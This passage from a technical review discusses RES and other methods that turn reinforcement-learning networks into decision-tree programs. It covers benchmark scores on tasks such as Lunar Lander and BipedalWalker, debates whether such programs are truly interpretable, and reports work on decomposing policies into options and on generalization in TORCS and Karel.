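The two branches differ only in the multipliers for I, the accumulated error. A strong L1 penalty on the output weights made the multipliers for P and D constant. The middle number in θ also stays fixed.

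In the second branch, the other two numbers in θ are 0.12 − 0.048z and 0.04 + 0.008z, apart from rounding, where z is the sum that the program compares with zero. When the rod is upright and still, z is negative and the program uses the fixed multipliers. When the rod hangs straight down and still, z is about 23.5 and the first multiplier for I is −1.0 instead of 0.12, so the accumulated error pushes the rod in the opposite direction.

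The PID program averaged −162.6 over 1,000 episodes. Orfanos compares that with the scores Verma and colleagues reported, −187.7 for PROPEL and −435.7 for NDPS. The comparison is loose because the scores come from separate experiments. The NDPS variant in Orfanos's own table scored −146.7, so the implementation and the choice of language clearly matter a great deal. Six-neuron RES also did better than the PID program, with −138.3, but its programs have up to 64 branches instead of two.

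### Lunar Lander

The thesis adds Lunar Lander, a task with discrete actions. A spacecraft has to land on a pad, and at each step the agent can fire the left, right or main engine or do nothing. The eight inputs are the craft's horizontal and vertical position (x and y), its horizontal and vertical velocity (vₓ and v_y), its angle and angular velocity (ω and ω̇), and two values (c_L and c_R) that are 1 when the left or right leg, respectively, touches the ground. The task counts as solved at an average score of 200.

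Orfanos and Lelis trained actors with only two hidden neurons, using PPO for 2 million steps. RES turned them into programs of depth five, with two tests for the neurons and three for the choice of action. The programs averaged 269.0 over five runs. An earlier method uses gradients to train a tree with smooth tests, then replaces them with hard ones. It scored 97.8 before the replacement and −88.0 after it. RES loses nothing when it turns a network into a program, because the translation is exact.

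The Lunar Lander program that Orfanos prints and explains comes from a different method, AugTree (Neurally Augmented Decision Trees). Like VIPER, AugTree imitates an oracle, but it also gives the tree-fitting algorithm the sums from the oracle's first hidden layer as extra inputs. A one-input test on one of these sums is an oblique test on the original inputs, so the algorithm gets useful oblique tests without having to search for their weights.

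AugTree solved the task with trees of depth two, the smallest that can choose between four actions, and at depth three it matched its oracle. VIPER needed depth eight to solve the task and about depth ten to match the oracle. The result held for oracles of four different sizes. Orfanos simplified one AugTree program by retraining its two lower tests with a penalty that removes inputs:

```
if −0.09x + 0.12y − 0.12vₓ + 0.27v_y + 0.22ω + 0.18ω̇ + 0.22c_L + 0.20c_R ≤ 0 then
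    if 0.45y + v_y ≤ −0.02 then fire the main engine
    else fire the left engine
else
    if c_L + c_R > 0 then do nothing
    else fire the right engine
```

The original scored 249.1 and the simplified version 246.8. The lower tests are easy to follow. The first fires the main engine when the craft's falling speed exceeds slightly under half its height, so the permitted speed shrinks as the craft nears the ground. The second turns the engines off once a leg touches down.

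The top test is harder to explain because it uses all eight inputs. Orfanos suggests that it may depend on the horizontal position, x, because the test determines which side engine is available, but x has the smallest coefficient of the eight. The thesis does not print a two-neuron RES program, so the score of 269.0 and the readable program come from different policies.

### Newer tree policies

All the RES scores date from 2023, and researchers have since found other ways to train trees with gradients. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* introduces DTSemNet, which trains an oblique tree in the form of a ReLU network. On BipedalWalker, its trees of depth seven averaged 325, compared with 315 for neural policies with the same number of parameters and 301 for the best RES policies. On Lunar Lander, its trees of depth five scored 252.5, below the 269.0 of two-neuron RES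 but above the 245 of DTSemNet's neural baseline.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that SYMPOL can train its trees inside PPO without changing the algorithm. Testing only one input at a time lowered its scores considerably on some tasks. In the 2024 experiments it scored −323 on Pendulum and −57 on Lunar Lander, where neural policies scored −191 and 241. Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to write the features of a controller and a random search to fit the weights. Their controllers scored 3,959 on HalfCheetah and 1,389 on Walker2D, well below six-neuron RES. None of these experiments included RES, and the training budgets differ, so small differences between the scores mean little.

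## Whether being a program makes a network interpretable

Orfanos and Lelis never tested whether people could understand their programs. They say interpretable models were the main aim of their research, but they assumed that oblique trees are interpretable, as Lee and Jaakkola, and Qiu and Zhu, had. The assumption is still common. For example, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses if-then rules to choose between an agent's skills, on the grounds that even people with little programming experience can usually read and change such rules.

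### What a reader gains from the program

The best argument for the assumption is that an unpruned RES program matches the network exactly, while an approximate explanation may be wrong about the state a reader is asking about. The reader can follow the program's tests for that state, find the formula that applies, and see from its coefficients how each input affects the action.

Some programs are also short enough to understand at a glance, like the simplified Mountain Car rule. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes a more practical example, a policy for managing part of a bridge. Its inputs include the proportions of that part in different condition states, from CS1 (good) to CS4 (severe damage). After pruning, the policy was an oblique tree with one test and two leaves, and it performed about as well as a neural network.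 The test uses the proportions in CS1 and CS2 to choose between maintenance and repair. An agency that requires rehabilitation whenever more than 10 percent is in CS4 can add that rule to the tree. It could also put the rule in front of a neural network, but the rest of the policy would be harder to understand. The researchers produced this tree by training a smooth tree directly, so it is evidence for short oblique trees in general, not for RES in particular.

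Trees also have a computational advantage. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues about questions such as which small change to the input would alter a decision. An algorithm can answer these questions for a decision tree in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size), but they are much harder to answer for networks with several layers. RES does not remove this difficulty, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the network.

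### Thousands of branches

A program's number of branches is 2 raised to its depth, so the depths that Orfanos and Lelis report for their pruned 32-neuron programs make the programs look smaller than they are.

| Task | Reported depth | Approximate number of branches |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 7.6 | 190 |
| Pendulum | 8.0 | 260 |
| Walker2D | 8.4 | 340 |
| Reacher | 9.0 | 510 |
| Hopper | 9.4 | 680 |
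| HalfCheetah | 11.0 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 11.1 | 2,200 |
| BipedalWalker | 12.3 | 5,000 |

On BipedalWalker, each leaf has four formulas, each with 24 weights and a constant, for a total of 100 coefficients. The 5,000 leaves contain about 500,000 coefficients. If the 32 neurons form a single hidden layer, the original network has only 932 parameters.

Even the six-neuron programs do not make it easier to work out an action by hand. For one BipedalWalker state, a person would need 144 multiplications for the six tests and 96 for the four leaf formulas, or 240 in total. The network has one hidden layer and takes the same 144 for its hidden neurons but at most 24 for its outputs, or 168 in total. The program does give the reader a formula that links the inputs directly to the action. But the reader can get the same formula from the network, without writing down the other 63 branches, by running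 it on that state, noting which neurons are active and multiplying out their weights.

Oblique tests are a further obstacle. Orfanos calls axis-aligned trees particularly interpretable because the reader has to think about only one input at each test. An example from *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which uses programs to choose scheduling rules, shows how much harder a weighted sum can be:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0 then MWR
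```

The MWR rule gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The paper explains that the test selects MWR when many operations are available (high AO) and their durations vary little (low ST). This explanation covers the two inputs with the largest weights but leaves out the other three, which can decide the outcome. Suppose all the inputs range from 0 to 1, AO and ST are both 0.5, and LD is 0. The program then selects MWR only if AM and JD add up to less than about 0.81. The paper says programmatic policies are more interpretable than neural ones, but leaves studies with human readers to future work.

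A network can have an equivalent program that is too long to read, and even a short program, such as the two-branch Pendulum program, can be hard to understand. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) calls its models interpretable because they combine decision trees with features written as code, though that code often runs to tens of thousands of lines of Python.

Equivalence is also symmetric. If equivalence to a readable tree were enough to make a network readable, the DTSemNet networks in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) would be as readable as the trees they encode.

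### Attempts to measure interpretability

Lelis also worked on a way to test the assumption that programmatic policies are interpretable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis point out that a neural network is itself a program in a language for adding layers and neurons, so a policy isn't necessarily interpretable just because it is a program. They think small oblique trees with few inputs are probably interpretable, but deep ones with many inputs probably aren't.

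Their LINT (LLM-based interpretability) score measures how well a program can be rebuilt from an explanation in ordinary language. One language model receives the program and writes the explanation, which may include numbers but must not use programming jargon or go through the code line by line. Another model checks the explanation for jargon. A third receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and makes five attempts to rebuild the program. The score is how closely the best attempt matches the original program's behaviour.

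Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles. They began with ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting and calculating square roots. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten, for a score of 1.0. They then tried programs that did the same tasks but had won a contest for unreadable C code, and GPT-4 rebuilt none of them.

The next test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and train units to fight. A search algorithm wrote 20 of the policies and people wrote the other ten. Bashir and colleagues made harder versions of each policy by adding code that never changes what the policy does. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

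| Policies | Original code | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the search algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With 23 useless lines added, the search algorithm's policies scored no better than a baseline that skipped the explanation and picked another of the 20 policies at random (0.733). All three versions of a policy behave identically, so the differences in score come entirely from how the code is written. This matters for RES because its unpruned programs can also contain a lot of code that no input reaches.

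Bashir and colleagues did not score any oblique trees or neural networks. The MicroRTS programs have meaningful commands, such as "harvest" and "attack the closest enemy", whereas almost everything a RES program does depends on its coefficients. An explanation listing thousands of coefficients would be little more than a copy of the code, and one without them would not contain enough information to rebuild the policy. LINT would therefore probably give long RES programs low scores, but nobody has published that test.

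The score also depends on which language model is used. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more information about a game than the people who are supposed to learn from the program, and they still regard studies with human users as the gold standard. A stronger model than GPT-4 might also rebuild programs that people find unreadable, which would raise the score without making the programs any clearer.

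Another approach is to measure properties of a policy that should affect its simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do in a given state. A 2025 framework by Kohler and colleagues distils expert networks into small programs and compares them using such measures instead of human readers. It treats decision trees and neural networks as equally valid kinds of policy. Ringer and Tokic build on this framework but keep only the trees, citing earlier work in which people found trees easier to interpret than neural policies. Their study therefore cannot show whether a tree is easier to follow than a small network.

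Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves. By that standard, the pruned BipedalWalker program, with 5,000 leaves, is much harder to interpret than a six-neuron program with at most 64. But this measure counts a leaf with one number the same as a leaf with 100 coefficients.

### Cutting a network into reusable parts

The tree can be useful even if nobody reads it. In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) cite the RES paper and also treat a network as a tree, which they use to find parts of a trained policy that might help with new tasks.

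Any subtree of the full tree is also a policy, because it maps a state to an action. The tests above a subtree determine whether certain neurons are active. Alikhasi and Lelis keep those neurons fixed and apply the subtree to every state, including states that the full tree would send down another branch. Each neuron can be fixed as active, fixed as inactive or left free, so a network with d hidden neurons in one layer has 3ᵈ sub-policies. Two neurons give nine sub-policies, including the original policy, and six give 729.

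Alikhasi and Lelis then put each sub-policy in a loop that runs it for a fixed number of steps. In reinforcement learning, this is called an option, a sequence of actions that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. They use the Levin loss to decide which options to keep. It estimates how many steps an agent choosing at random would need to reproduce a known successful path.

Suppose the path has ten steps and the agent has three actions. An agent acting at random has a 1 in 3¹⁰ chance of following the path, so the loss is 10 × 3¹⁰, or 590,490. If one added option covers five steps at a time, the agent has to choose correctly only twice, from four possibilities each time, and the loss falls to 10 × 4², or 160. Each added option also gives the agent one more way to choose wrongly, so the algorithm adds options one by one and stops when the loss no longer falls.

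In one experiment, the agents first learned to cross 9-by-9 grids with a single wall, then had to find a goal in a 19-by-19 grid divided into four rooms. Over 24 runs, several methods did well when the agent and the goal were in the same room. When the two were in rooms that did not adjoin, only the agents with options from cut-up networks learned the best route. On one such route, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. Cutting up the networks helped, since options made from whole policies did not work as well.

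In the other experiment, each move on the grid required a particular sequence of actions. Most methods performed similarly on a 3-by-3 grid, but on a 6-by-6 grid the agents with the new options learned fastest. Alikhasi and Lelis used small networks so that they could check every sub-policy, since a network with 32 hidden neurons would have almost two quadrillion.

### Performance outside the training conditions

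Researchers have also argued that programmatic policies generalize better than networks to situations not seen in training. This cannot be true of an unpruned RES program, because it chooses the same action in every state as the network it was translated from. Any advantage must come from a difference in the policies' inputs, what they can compute, or how they were learned.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, including Lelis, looked for such differences in earlier experiments in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025). In TORCS, NDPS programs had completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where neural policies crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks.

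Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track. Of those, 76 percent could also complete one unfamiliar track and 69 percent another. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks succeeded, but all four also completed both unfamiliar tracks. But on the easier training track, the networks averaged 77 seconds a lap, slower than both the original networks and the NDPS program.

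Karel is a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid. Earlier researchers had compared neural policies with programs from LEAPS, a method that searches for programs with loops. Their networks either took the whole grid as input or used a complicated form of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues instead trained a simple network whose only inputs were the cells around the robot, which the programs also used, and the robot's last action. They trained the policies on grids no larger than 12 by 12 and tested them on the same tasks on 100-by-100 grids, where a perfect score is 1.

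| Task | LEAPS programs | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Rajabpour and colleagues think the restricted view helped because it removed information that matched the right action in training only by coincidence. For example, an agent that sees only the nearby cells of a maze can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in mazes of any size.

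RES cannot produce loops, such as Orfanos and Lelis's example "while not facing a wall, move to the right". But the environment calls the policy again at every step, so "if not facing a wall, move to the right" has the same effect. Rajabpour and colleagues make a similar point about a task in which a car has to move back and forth to leave a tight parking space. A decision tree could encode this behaviour if its inputs included the last action.

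Only 2 of the 30 programmatic policies and none of the 15 neural policies learned to leave the space from all 100 test positions. On average, though, the neural policies succeeded slightly more often, in 18 percent of attempts compared with 16 percent for the programmatic policies.

The lack of loops and data structures matters more when a task needs memory that grows. Rajabpour and colleagues designed a maze with few walls, where following a wall does not work and the agent has to remember where it has been. They used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to write a policy in Python. After 21 rounds it had found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to explore next. The program scored 1.00 on 100-by-100 mazes, while neural policies with a built-in memory averaged 0.11.

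The comparison has weaknesses. The neural policies scored only 0.09 on the 20-by-20 mazes they trained on, so they failed to learn the task. The program's score comes from a single run, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant parts of the maze. But the program does use a queue that grows with the maze, which a RES program cannot keep because it has a fixed number of inputs and no memory of its own.

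The abstract of a talk by Lelis, *Programmatic policies*, likewise says that the advantages of programmatic policies depend on the language. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, again including Lelis, had a neural network learn its own language. They trained it to shift sequences to the left by one to five places. The network learned one instruction for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two, then combined them to make longer shifts than any in its training. For a shift of eight places, it used four single shifts and two double ones. The instructions are just numbers, 231 and 476, so a reader has to work out what each one does to understand the program.
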